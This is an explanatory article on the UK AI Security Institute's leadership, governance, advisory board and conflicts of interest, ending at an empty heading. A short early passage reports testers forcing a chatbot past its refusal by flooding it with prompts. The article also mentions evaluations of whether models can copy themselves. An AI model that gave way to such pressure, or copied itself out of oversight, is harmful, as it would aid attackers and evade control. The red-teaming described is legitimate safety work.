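# Leadership and advisory roles of the UK AI Security Institute

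## What is the AI Security Institute, and to whom do its leaders answer?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before release, and report their findings to ministers, the companies that build the models and allied governments. The institute also researches how to make such models safer and funds outside researchers to do the same. In June 2026, AISI's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute also had over £15 million for grants and priority access to government computing capacity worth more than £1.5 billion.

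AISI calls its tests evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as how far it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature of May 2026, describes four specialists testing a chatbot's safeguards. When the chatbot refused to give them the ingredients of a biological weapon, they ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts until it answered. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The staff pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

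AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the American company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ministers chose this arrangement at the start. Under the founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would not act as a regulator, certify any system as "safe", or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. AISI's leaders can therefore choose what to test and advise on the results, but they have no power to stop a launch.

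### Four names since April 2023

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the body in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* used that name for the body when it covered the choice of Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. On 7 September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that it changed its name because the risks that most concerned it came from frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

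In November 2023, the month of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. It also narrowed the remit to safety work, which covered evaluations, basic research, and the exchange of information between companies, governments and academics. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the taskforce's other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, for its own policy teams. The research team, chair and advisory board carried over to the institute.

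The institute has had its current name since 14 February 2025. Ministers wanted the name to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", according to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*. The article lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse among the concerns. The AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham's government announced in July 2026 is a separate body, although its name resembles those the institute had in 2023.

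### The chain of command in a British ministry

Politicians lead a ministry. The secretary of state, a member of the cabinet, decides policy and answers to Parliament for what the ministry does, and junior ministers take charge of parts of the work. Civil servants work under them and stay when governments change. The most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, runs the ministry day to day and is normally its accounting officer, who must answer personally to Parliament for how the ministry spends its money. Directors general report to the permanent secretary, and each oversees a group of directorates. A director runs each directorate.

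Spending authority follows the same hierarchy. Parliament votes funds to the ministry, the Treasury limits what the ministry may approve alone, and the permanent secretary delegates budgets to those below. A director who wants to spend beyond the delegated limit has to ask someone more senior.

AISI started low in this hierarchy. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" but added that it was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and its spending went through the department's accounts under the usual Treasury controls. The AI Security Institute has since described itself on its website as a directorate of the department. If the ordinary pattern held, its director reported to the permanent secretary through a director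 general. This is an inference, because the taskforce's account of its accountability mentions the chair, the permanent secretary and ministers, but no director general.

Some public bodies are more independent of ministers than AISI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, exists under a 2022 Act of Parliament and has its own board. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) lists Matt Clifford as non-executive chair. AISI has no such Act and no governing board, only an External Advisory Board, on which Clifford also served as vice-chair. Because AISI is part of a ministry, it is not a legal person in its own right, so the ministry employs its staff and is legally responsible for its contracts.

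Ministers can therefore rename AISI, change its remit, move it or close it without a vote in Parliament. By 2026 they had done all of these except close it. Its funding has no legal protection either. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute showed that it still needed the money. The department also promised to start recruiting a chief executive, a title more usual in bodies at arm's length from ministers. The undated staff list on the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page includes a director, Oliver Ilott, but no chief executive.

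Parliament therefore reaches AISI mostly through ministers. Kyle, the secretary of state in 2025, promised in a letter to keep both Houses informed of its work. Select committees, the groups of MPs who examine each department, can also approach officials directly, although by convention civil servants who give evidence speak on behalf of their ministers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, for example, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken until September to confirm a meeting requested in July and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He set a deadline for a reply and copied the letter to the minister for AI.

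### Outsiders and civil servants

The chair is outside this hierarchy. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) describes him as a ministerial direct appointee of the secretary of state. The department's registers of interests (2024) define such an appointment as one to a "non-statutory office", usually short-term and advisory.

An outside appointee differs from a director most clearly in line authority, the power to assign work to staff, judge how they do it and overrule them. A director's grade gives them that power over a directorate, but an outside appointee has it only if someone grants it, and the general definition of a direct appointment does not include it. A permanent secretary can also delegate a budget to a director and hold that person to account for it, whereas an adviser can recommend spending but needs an official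 to approve it. Hogarth may have had more influence than this category of appointment suggests, because he was a chair with a prime minister's backing.

A director answers through officials to the permanent secretary, but Hogarth, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported jointly to the prime minister and the secretary of state, so he could reach the top of government without going through the civil service. Some of the department's rules still applied to him. He agreed with the permanent secretary how to handle his conflicts of interest, and *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February 2025 edition) records that he would continue working at his investment firm, Plural.

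An outsider can also criticise a prime minister's decision in public, which a serving director could hardly do. After Burnham abolished DSIT, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Directors, by contrast, move between posts inside the state. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to be interim director in October 2025. He returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

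Advisers to the prime minister hold posts at No. 10 that give them no authority over AISI. Clifford was the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser from January 2025, according to the dates in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), that the role took one day a week. Jade Leung later advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and any authority she had over AISI's staff came from the AISI post.

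### Which department houses AISI now?

AISI is almost certainly now part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, although the evidence appears to conflict. The government has given no date for the transfer.

Burnham broke up DSIT when he took office in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of 22 July, distributes DSIT's functions among other departments and states that responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". It places the new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which the same reforms created to house No. 10 and the core functions that serve the cabinet. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also interpreted the changes as giving these two organisations responsibility for AI.

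The details took longer to settle. On 6 August, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quoted the MP Chi Onwurah's complaint that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers. The same month, UKTN called DSIT a scrapped department. Yet an October copy of AISI's home page still presented the institute as a directorate of DSIT. So did the footer of the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI posted on 30 November. The letter calls de Zoete and Burnikell AISI's "Directors".

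The website is the weaker evidence, because its description of AISI as a research organisation within DSIT was already there in June, before the break-up, and appears not to have been updated. The Cabinet Office, meanwhile, has been acting as AISI's parent department. When Anthropic's reported refusal to share its model became news in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded for AISI, LBC reported. Later that month the department published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Byrne addressed his copy to Kanishka Narayan as minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

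If that reading is right, AISI's director now answers to Cabinet Office officials and ministers. Narayan attends cabinet and is the minister most directly concerned. The Cabinet Office's register of interests for 2025–26 lists Cat Little as the department's permanent secretary, but the July fact sheet does not name the accounting officer for AISI after the move.

### Who held which post

Hogarth was still chair after the change of government. The last term in his register ended on 9 December 2025, but AISI's website listed him as chair in June 2026, and Raconteur also called him chair in its article on Burnham's first decisions. It is unclear on what basis he stayed after December 2025. The Cabinet Office did not name the chair when it announced Leung as vice-chair on 23 September, so the latest evidence that Hogarth was still in post is from the summer.

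| Post | Holder | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | 12 June 2023 to at least July 2026 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Raconteur |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | From September 2026 | Cabinet Office |
| Vice-chair, External Advisory Board | Matt Clifford | September 2023 to at least January 2026 | Frontier AI Taskforce; ARIA |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | September 2023 to October 2025 at the latest | Frontier AI Taskforce; Hersey |
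| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | October 2025 to August 2026 | Hersey; UKTN |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | From August 2026 | UKTN |
| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | From August 2026 | UKTN |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | 2024 to September 2026 | AI Safety Institute; Cabinet Office |
| Chief scientist (earlier a research director) | Geoffrey Irving | By February 2025 to at least June 2026 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute |
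| Research director | Yarin Gal | September 2023 to at least 2024 | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute |
| Research director | Chris Summerfield | By February 2025 to at least June 2026 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute |
| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser (No. 10) | Matt Clifford | January 2025 to January 2026 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Prime Minister's Adviser on AI (No. 10) | Jade Leung | By June 2026 to September 2026 | AI Security Institute; Cabinet Office |

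## What could the outside chair decide?

Ian Hogarth, the investor who has chaired AISI since it was a taskforce, had little formal power. Ministers decided what the body was for, and civil servants controlled its money and staff. Hogarth's influence came from recruiting people and speaking for the institute in public. He probably decided more in practice than the documents show, especially in the summer of 2023, when hardly anyone else in the taskforce knew the field.

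### The appointment of June 2023

The government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the investment firm Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, then Chloe Smith. The press release does not name who chose him. He was formally a direct appointee of the secretary of state, but Sunak publicly welcomed him as the leader of "our expert taskforce" and very likely approved the choice.

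The government also promised that the taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, so that the chair and his team could make decisions quickly. Neither the press release nor Hogarth's first four progress reports give a spending limit for the taskforce or show whether the chair or an official held the authority. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce added that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Most likely, officials held the authority and used it on Hogarth's advice.

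The announcement did not give Hogarth's length of term, hours or pay. According to the register of interests kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, his first term ran for eighteen months from 12 June 2023, his second for two months and his third for ten, to 9 December 2025. These are short terms for someone building a permanent body, and a minister could have removed him by letting one lapse. Both renewals came under the Labour government elected in July 2024, so he kept the confidence of ministers from two parties.

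The register does not cover his hours or pay. The most likely public record of both is a minister's answer from December 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, which gave the pay, time commitment and end date of DSIT's direct appointments. The AI Security Institute still named him as chair on its website in November 2026, whatever the basis of his post after December 2025. The page also listed Jade Leung as vice-chair, so someone had updated it since September.

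### Hiring and partnerships

Hogarth came closest to making decisions himself when he hired staff. When he arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, an adviser to the secretary of state who had paused his PhD to join the department. Hogarth recalled in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that the two of them did the first hiring in July 2023.

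He had already appealed for candidates on Twitter. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with AI safety researchers, quoted his message: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". The poster, who had no connection with the taskforce, cited Hogarth's Financial Times article calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI as a sign that he was serious about extreme risks. Few career officials could have drawn on such a reputation when recruiting.

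Most of this work was persuasion. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because it could not match AI companies' pay. Instead, it offered them a mission as part of the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. One potential recruit told Hogarth in July 2023 that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

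Hogarth could identify the director he wanted, but he needed other people's consent to appoint him. In September 2023 he wrote that "we've brought in" Oliver Ilott as director, and then thanked the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for releasing Ilott from his job at No. 10. DSIT also had to agree to employ Ilott.

Hogarth measured his progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience, which he called the team's core performance indicator. The total rose from three years in June 2023 to 50 after eleven weeks, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This was a sensible measure for a body that had started with one researcher, but it counted one person with twenty years of experience the same as ten people with two years each. It also did not show how good the team's evaluations were.

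The number of outside partners grew just as quickly, from 11 under the taskforce at the end of October 2023 to more than 20 under the institute by February 2024. The partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. The progress reports do not give contract values or name the officials who approved the agreements.

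The strongest documentary sign that Hogarth shared in formal decisions is a condition of his appointment. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he agreed to withdraw from procurement decisions about any company in which he had a financial interest. The department may have added the condition purely as a precaution, but it would have had little purpose if the chair had played no part in procurement. He therefore probably helped to choose suppliers, even though an official had to approve the payments.

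### Speaking for the institute

Hogarth's main public tool as chair was the four progress reports he wrote between September 2023 and May 2024. In the second, he compared them to the updates start-ups send investors. The comparison is loose, because investors expect accounts and none of the reports shows how much of the initial £100 million the body had spent. That information belonged in DSIT's annual accounts. The reports worked better as recruitment notices. All four invite researchers to apply for jobs, and the first does so twice.

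Hogarth also represented the taskforce in person. In autumn 2023 he travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet AI companies and researchers, and learned that some researchers had, without his knowledge, been urging their contacts to join the taskforce. The taskforce depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so such visits mattered. He shared this work with politicians. Sunak had announced the companies' promise of access in June, and the taskforce then worked with the companies to put it into practice. When the institute opened that November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* carried a short statement from Hogarth below longer ones from Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary.

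Hogarth called the body "a start-up inside government" in both of the 2023 reports. He returned to the description in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), where he left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". In November 2026 the institute's website still described AISI as designed like a start-up in government. The description fits the speed of the hiring and the mix of people, but a start-up's founder can normally sign contracts and dismiss staff, and Hogarth had no documented power to do either.

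### Decisions that ministers and officials kept

The chair of a public body with its own Act of Parliament usually leads a board that approves the budget and holds the chief executive to account. AISI has only an advisory board, so Hogarth could not use a board vote to overrule the director or the permanent secretary if they disagreed with him, although he could take the disagreement to the prime minister.

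This limited him most in decisions about money and staff. Hogarth told researchers that "we" had £100 million, but an official had to authorise any spending. He also had no general power to instruct civil servants. When Ilott arrived as director, Hogarth described leading the civil service team as Ilott's job.

Hogarth could give evidence to Parliament but could not answer to it for the department. A UK Parliament transcript from September 2023 shows him as a witness before a House of Lords committee, alongside representatives of the company Stability AI and the Alan Turing Institute. In the same month, a member of the Lords asked what the government was doing to help the taskforce. A minister had to give the official reply. In *Artificial Intelligence*, that minister, Camrose (2023), cited the £100 million and named Hogarth as chair.

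Ministers also made the decisions that shaped the institute itself. Hogarth credited Sunak and Donelan with deciding to turn the taskforce into a permanent body. Donelan signed the agreement to work with the American AI Safety Institute in April 2024 and announced a similar partnership with Canada the following month. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", according to the statement on the UK Parliament website. Publicly, Hogarth's part was to comment on the change as chair, in remarks quoted by SC Media UK. He may well have argued for some of these decisions in private, but the public documents do not record his advice to ministers.

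### After the director and research leaders arrived

By early 2024 the institute had staff doing much of the work that Hogarth had initially done himself. Ilott ran the civil service team. In February Hogarth introduced Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as research directors alongside Yarin Gal. He invited applicants to work with the three directors and with Leung, who had joined from OpenAI the previous October. The institute then had 23 technical researchers.

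Three months later it had more than 30, and Leung had become chief technology officer. Hogarth listed her and the three research directors, but not himself, as the "research leadership team". Much of his May report presents work by the institute's staff, such as its first published test results and Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. He discusses his own part mainly in the account of the first year and in a passage thanking those who had shown him "how the sausage is made".

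There is less evidence of Hogarth's activity after May 2024. Documents from 2025 and 2026 record his title and public comments but hardly any decisions. When Adam Beaumont left as interim director in August 2026, the institute thanked him for guiding it "through rapid growth", UKTN reported. In 2023, Hogarth had reported the team's growth as the main achievement. This suggests that Hogarth moved from building the organisation to advising and representing it, but the evidence is incomplete because a chair with access to the prime minister can have a great deal of influence that public documents don't record.

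The end of DSIT in July 2026 made Hogarth's position less clear, because he had partly reported to its secretary of state, a post that no longer existed. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* covers AISI's move to the centre of government but does not mention its chair. It is much more specific about the new AI Taskforce, whose chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary and to the AI minister, who leads it. The government had never set out the division between chair and management so plainly for Hogarth, although his post seems to have worked in much the same way.

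### His investments in AI companies

When Hogarth was appointed, he owned shares in companies that the taskforce might test or hire. This created a conflict of interest because a favourable evaluation could raise the value of his holdings, and unpublished results could help Plural decide where to invest. The government acknowledged the conflict when it announced his appointment, and said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

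The register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists four of Hogarth's investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at a price based on their value in June 2023, so he gained nothing from any later rise. Under a different arrangement, he will receive no personal financial gain from his shares in Stability AI. The register has no details of how that arrangement works. Stability AI's head of public policy gave evidence beside him in the Lords.

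He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT had judged it outside the taskforce's scope. The sale was a wise precaution, because Faculty was a taskforce partner by October 2023. The register gives no date for the sale, so it is unclear whether he still owned the shares when the partnership began. If he did, his promise to stay out of procurement decisions should have applied to Faculty.

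Hogarth worked at Plural and chaired another company, Phasecraft. He promised not to share non-public information from his government role with his outside interests, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. The agreement makes an exception where he is a minority, passive investor in a collective fund, so it would allow him an indirect stake in a company whose models AISI tests.

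Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, questioned these arrangements in a letter of 22 September 2023 and asked for more information on how the government was dealing with his potential conflicts. The permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied, describing a full review and a joint statement of the agreed measures, which both of them had signed. The permanent secretary declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive and offered a summary instead.

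The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published a register of Hogarth's interests in October 2024, sixteen months after he started. The register shows which companies the agreement covered, but DSIT alone judged which ones were in scope. Because that judgement could go out of date as the institute took on new work, the government had promised regular checks in June 2023. The register does not record whether anyone carried them out.

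## Who sat on the advisory board, and what did it do?

Hogarth recruited seven people to the External Advisory Board in the summer of 2023. They came from AI research, national security, medicine and the prime minister's team for the upcoming AI Safety Summit. Their job was to advise the taskforce, and later the institute. The announcements, progress reports and ministers' answers that mention the board record no decisions by it, and it probably had no power to make any.

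### The seven members

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced the board on 7 September 2023, in its first progress report.

| Member | Post in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute | AI research |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit | AI safety research |
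| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | National security |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | National security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | National security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and professor of GP education | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Prime minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit and chair of ARIA | Technology investment |

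Bengio, the best known of them, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Collins was the least public figure. According to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, the government added "IYKYK" to his entry, short for "if you know you know". The version now on the government's website has an ordinary biography.

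Hogarth wrote in the progress report that several risks from frontier models "touch areas of national security", so he wanted leading AI researchers and senior security officials on the same board. He chose Stokes-Lampard because, as a practising doctor, she could see how chatbots were affecting diagnosis, and because she had led two of the medical profession's main bodies. The government said in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that Clifford would be vice-chair "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit".

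The word "external" in the board's name is a little misleading, because four of the seven members, though outside the taskforce, worked for the government in some capacity. Keast-Butler, Collins and van Someren were serving officials, and Clifford was representing the prime minister. Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers, and neither worked for a company whose models the taskforce would test. That suited a body set up so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

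### What the security officials could contribute

If the taskforce wanted to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, an AI researcher could get the chatbot to answer but might not be able to tell whether the answer was dangerous. Judging that takes someone who knows which steps attackers usually fail at and what information is already easy to find, and some of that knowledge is secret.

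Clifford told MPs on 8 November 2023 that private companies could not test adequately for some national-security risks because they did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, hearing transcript, 2023). Donelan added in a letter to a Lords committee that such tests could also have legal consequences for private actors, though she did not name the laws involved (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

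The security members could also use their positions and contacts to help the taskforce. Keast-Butler could tell GCHQ's specialists to assist it, which Bengio could only recommend. Collins worked at the centre of government, where he could bring a worrying test result to the attention of the people who would have to respond. Van Someren had been an entrepreneur and venture capitalist before he became a government scientist, so he knew both business and government. These are inferences from their jobs, since the government has not described what any of them did for the board. GCHQ's link with the institute lasted, and in 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director.

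Secrecy may have limited what the whole board could discuss. Bengio worked in Canada and Christiano in the United States, and the announcements do not mention security clearances for either. If they had none, the officials could not have shared classified details at a full meeting. The most useful exchanges would then have been between the agencies and the taskforce's own cleared staff, which did not strictly require a board.

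Hogarth nonetheless told peers he believed Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

### Objections to the membership

Baroness Harding, a member of that committee, was less impressed. At the same hearing, five days after the announcement, she pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She drew a comparison with Mary Warnock, whose report in the 1980s shaped Britain's law on fertility treatment and embryo research, and reminded Hogarth that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. She asked who would think about vulnerable people and everyday harms. Hogarth replied that he was only eleven weeks into the job and would announce more members.

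Her criticism had some merit, because broader advisory groups were closing at the time. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, ended in 2023 when its members' terms ran out. The government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a public body that worked on the responsible use of data and AI. A former member of that board told The Record that the taskforce's idea of safety differed from "the more general views of safety and governance that others might have".

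The taskforce still worked on social harms without an ethicist on the board. It brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help design social evaluations. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that taskforce researchers at the Bletchley summit demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the user was working class. An ethicist might still have argued for giving social harms more weight relative to cyber and biological threats.

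Other critics worried about conflicts of interest. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, named Clifford among the people it was concerned about (Byline Times, 2023). He had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, the start-up investor he co-founded, and returned after the summit. The progress report that announced Christiano's appointment also announced a partnership with ARC Evals, which had grown out of his Alignment Research Center.

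The taskforce promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but it did not explain how the policy applied to either man. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* gives a garbled account of the members' terms, describing them as joining both "in their individual capacity" and as representatives of their organisations. It also mentions a restriction on procurement, probably like the one Hogarth accepted. The contradiction about capacity matters most for Keast-Butler, since advice from GCHQ carries more weight than one official's personal opinion.

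### Terms of reference, meetings and decisions

The government described the board's purpose only in general terms. Ministers told Parliament that members would "guide and shape" the taskforce's work. Camrose, the minister who answered for the taskforce in the Lords, said the board would help to guide safety research before the summit. The University of Birmingham, where Stokes-Lampard was a professor, expected members to contribute on safety, the use of AI in public services and AI's effects on society. All three statements date from the board's first weeks and describe its planned work.

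In October 2023, an MP asked for the terms of reference of both the AI Council and the taskforce. The minister's reply, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), gave the length of council members' terms but nothing equivalent for the taskforce. The MP did not ask separately about the advisory board. The 2023 announcements and the fourth progress report also don't include the board's terms of reference, minutes or meeting dates. It is therefore unclear how often the board met, who set its agenda, or whether Hogarth had to consult it before making decisions.

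Other government advisory groups on AI have been more open. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* sets out that council's role and a deadline for reviewing the document. The Government Digital Service has published the goals of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel and the date of the panel's first meeting, 2 March 2026. The difference may be justified, because a board that includes the head of GCHQ has more to keep secret, but the board could have published its terms of reference or a list of meetings without revealing any threat information. Freedom of Information releases may one day fill some of the gaps, although the Act exempts information that GCHQ supplies.

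In September 2023, ministers told Parliament that a senior DSIT official oversaw the taskforce's civil servants and reported to the permanent secretary. The chain of responsibility they described did not include the board. The board could advise Hogarth and the staff, but nobody in that chain had a stated duty to take its advice.

The board's clearest effect was on Bengio's own work for the government. Emran Mian, then a director general at DSIT, told MPs that the board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". By then the government had commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on AI safety, though Mian did not suggest that the board had recommended this.

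The board's advice may have improved AISI's early tests without determining which risks they covered. By May 2024 the institute was testing models for cyber and chemical-biological risks, which were natural concerns for the board's security members. But Hogarth had already named cyber and biological threats as central risks in the report that announced the board, so they were a reason for appointing those members. His thanks to the board in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report do not show whether it influenced the choice of risks, because he wrote only that the members had "supported us over the past year".

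It is unclear whether the board's members were formally ministerial appointees. Parallel Parliament's copy of the December 2025 answer on DSIT's direct ministerial appointments has no entry for the board, and lists Bengio only as chair of the international report, at 26 days a year. But the list is incomplete for appointments before July 2024, so the seven may have been ministerial appointees when they started. Hogarth's last term as chair of the institute was for ten days a year, which suggests that a seat on his advisory board took less time than that.

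### The board after 2023

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the board moved with it. Two of the reasons for choosing its members soon weakened. A doctor had been included partly because of the work on AI in public services. DSIT's policy teams kept that work, although the institute continued to study AI's effects on society. Ministers had said they made Clifford vice-chair because of his summit job, which ended on 10 November.

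Two days before that, the MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the institute. He said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders" and promised to support the institute in whatever way it asked. He did not mention that he was already vice-chair of its advisory board. He kept that title and later advised another prime minister on AI.

In April 2024, the US Department of Commerce made Christiano head of AI safety at the American AI Safety Institute. The two governments had just agreed to work together on testing, so his experience in London may have been useful to both. Staying on the British board could also have been awkward, since he would have been advising one government's institute while working for another's. It is unclear whether he left. In May, Hogarth named Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins as members, but made clear that the list was incomplete.

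He did not name any new members then, eight months after promising some. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's "about" page still mentioned an advisory board, made up of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio". The description no longer mentioned medicine, and it named only Bengio. The page is good evidence that AISI still claimed to have a board, but weak evidence that the board was meeting, since parts of the website have stayed unchanged long after becoming outdated. Leung's appointment as vice-chair of the institute is not evidence that the board was meeting either, because that is a different title from Clifford's.

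### The panel behind Bengio's international report

The board is easy to confuse with the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, partly because the taskforce's first progress report called its own group an "expert advisory board". Bengio is a member of AISI's board and receives advice from the panel.

Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to the report as a shared summary of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. It does not recommend policies. Bengio chairs it, and AISI houses the small secretariat that supports him. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the panel has nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Clifford had told MPs that the nominees would mostly be academics from outside government. The UK government's July 2025 list is more mixed. For example, Brazil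 chose a professor at the University of São Paulo, while Canada chose its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer.

Panel members advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings in their own countries. They have no stated role in running AISI or choosing which models it tests. The panel's published rules require the report to acknowledge disagreement among experts and allow it to include dissenting views.

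## What did the civil-service director control?

The director ran AISI day to day. He kept it within its budget, oversaw hiring and security, and advised ministers. Hogarth, the chair, had no documented authority over money, staff or security. The director did not control pay, recruitment rules or the main agreements with companies and governments. By 2026 he seems to have shared part of the management with Jade Leung, the chief technology officer.

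### Budget, operations and security clearance

The most detailed account of the part of the institute the director ran is a spring 2026 job advert for one of his deputies, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. The deputy would keep the institute within its annual budget, plan its workforce, support procurement and oversee information security for about 250 staff. Adam Beaumont, then interim director, chaired the selection panel.

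The deputy would report to the "AISI Director / CTO", so either both would manage the post or AISI had not decided which of them would. Either way, Leung, as CTO, had a claim to authority over operations that Hogarth and the research directors do not appear to have had. The deputy also sat on AISI's Executive Committee, though it is unclear whether Hogarth attended its meetings.

The director managed the budget but did not set it, and the amount he could spend without asking someone more senior is not public. He also relied on other parts of government for buildings, computing capacity and software approvals. His deputy's duties included securing these and dealing with the officials who controlled them.

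Applicants for the deputy's post had to already hold Security Check clearance, which allows regular access to secret material. This ruled out most people from AI companies, whom AISI otherwise tried hard to recruit. The director could refuse to hire someone without clearance but could not grant it, because a central government service does the vetting.

The director's authority probably extended to the researchers too. According to the UK government's official biography *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell set research strategy and led the technical teams as deputy director of AISI's Research Unit. Deputy directors normally report to a director, so the director could influence research through Burnikell without being a scientist himself.

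### Hiring and pay

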